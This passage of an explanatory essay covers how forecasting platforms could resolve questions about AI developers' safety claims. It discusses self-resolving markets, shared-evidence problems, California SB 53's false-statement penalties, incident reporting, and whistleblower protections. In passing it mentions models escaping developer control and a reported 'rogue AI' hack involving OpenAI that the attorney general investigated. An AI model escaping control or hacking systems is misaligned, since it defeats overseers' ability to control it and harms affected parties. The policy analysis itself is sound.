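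Most forecasters earn money if they move the forecast closer to this final figure and lose money if they move it away. Under the logarithmic scoring rule that Srinivasan and colleagues use, a forecaster who raises the probability from 50% to 60% gains 0.10 points if the final figure is 80% and loses 0.10 if it is 30%. The last few forecasters get a flat fee instead, because they might otherwise profit by misleading the final forecaster. Earlier forecasters have less influence on the final forecaster because new information arrives in between. With a 2% chance of closing after each forecast, a market would collect 50 forecasts on average.

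If everyone repeats the same number, nobody improves on the previous forecast, so nobody earns anything. This removes the reward the depot inspectors had for passing everything.

An ordinary market that pays out according to its own closing price lacks these protections. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes such a market as a bubble with no fundamental value. It discusses a market on whether scientific studies would replicate, which the organizers settled at final prices because the replications took too long. The market had correctly predicted 75% of the results, but that isn't evidence for settling markets this way, because traders had expected real results to decide their payoffs.

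The design by Srinivasan and colleagues also needs testing with real people. The researchers call this the most important next step and note that earlier tests of related methods had mixed results.

### When every rater reads the same statement

These methods work best when raters have separate evidence. Suppose three people each judge a question correctly 70% of the time, and Yes and No are initially equally likely. If they investigate independently and all say Yes, the chance that Yes is correct is 93%. If they all rely on the same company report, and the report is right 70% of the time, the chance is only 70%. An organizer who sees only their answers can't tell which case applies.

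Higher pay wouldn't solve this problem, because raters who believe the report are already giving their honest opinion. Srinivasan and colleagues assume that forecasters' private information is independent once the true answer is fixed. In a self-resolving market about the parcel company's vans, the first person to read the annual report would move the forecast toward it. Later forecasters would have read it too and would leave the forecast about there, so the first person would profit even if the report were false.

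Shared evidence is less of a problem if raters can also gather their own. Drivers could each report on the vans at their own depot, and several laboratories could test how persuasive a released model is. But outsiders have no separate evidence about a rating that OpenAI never published.

### Penalties for false statements in California

Drivers might be afraid to contradict their employer, and the employer might be less careful if a false report wouldn't cost it much. California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, tries to address both problems for developers of the most powerful AI models. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) prohibits these developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. It makes an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

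A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law covers only certain causes, such as help with making weapons of mass destruction or a model escaping its developer's control, and persuasion isn't one of them.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not make false or misleading statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Only these developers face the law's fines, which can reach $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for the fines. Lawmakers originally proposed a maximum of $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. They also added the good-faith exception by amendment.

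If the chance of a successful lawsuit is 10%, a $1 million fine outweighs only gains of less than $100,000, which is very little for a company of this size. The penalty alone is therefore a weak reason to be honest, though several violations could bring several fines, and the bad publicity might hurt more than the fines.

The law may do more to ensure that developers report at all. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They can change their frameworks, but they must publish any material change and the reason for it within 30 days. This makes a change of definition easier for a forecaster to notice, although it doesn't preserve the old measure.

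Companies can redact these documents, for example to protect trade secrets, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can. They must also keep the unredacted text for five years. If some of that text came out later, it could help settle a question with a late enough cutoff.

Other information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. An earlier version of the bill would have made those assessments public. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

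These reports are exempt from public records requests. Starting in 2027, the office will publish an annual report with anonymized, combined information about incidents. That might settle a question about how many incidents companies reported, but probably not one about whether a particular company had an incident.

The definition of an incident is narrow too. For example, losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law didn't apply to a hack involving OpenAI.

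California's attorney general opened an investigation into an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 29, 2026, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A subpoena can force a company to hand over evidence, which a forecasting site can't do, but the public may not see that evidence for years, if at all.

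Outsiders may not know which companies SB 53 covers. It applies to developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and companies often keep secret how many they use. In January 2026, OpenAI was the only publicly known large developer under the law, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. When California's technology department recommends updates to the law's definitions, it must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

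New York and Illinois have also passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting for advanced AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Protection for whistleblowers

A false statement is riskier for a company if its employees can safely report it. Suppose 100 employees know that a safety report is false, and each independently has a 1% chance of telling the authorities. The chance that at least one does is 63%. If only five employees know, the chance is 5%. A company can therefore reduce its risk by letting fewer employees know, even if the law protects them all.

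SB 53 forbids companies to retaliate against employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents if those employees report a catastrophic danger that they have reasonable cause to believe is real. It isn't clear exactly which employees count as responsible. LawAI explains that other employees are also protected when they report violations of the law, including false statements about a company's safety framework.

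Lawmakers removed contractors from the whistleblower protections in California's AI bill, and outside evaluators aren't protected either. This is a serious gap because AI companies often use contractors to test their models. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) also reports that late amendments narrowed who qualified.

The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating, which a large developer would hardly notice. A lawsuit by the employee could cost much more. If the employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. Courts can also order the company to stop retaliating during the case.

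The main limitation of SB 53 for forecasting is that it protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists or the public. An employee's report might lead to a lawsuit that eventually reveals the truth, but a forecasting site can't use the report itself. The attorney general will publish only anonymized, combined information about these reports, starting in 2027.

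The European Union's whistleblower directive covers more people, including contractors and, as LawAI notes, whistleblowers' family members. In limited circumstances it also protects people who go public, for example when authorities have failed to act on an earlier report. The EU's AI Act applies the directive to reports of violations of the act.

The AI Act also lets the European Commission demand information from companies that provide general-purpose AI models. If a company supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The threat of a fine gives companies a reason to answer accurately, but the Commission doesn't have to publish their answers in time to settle a forecast.
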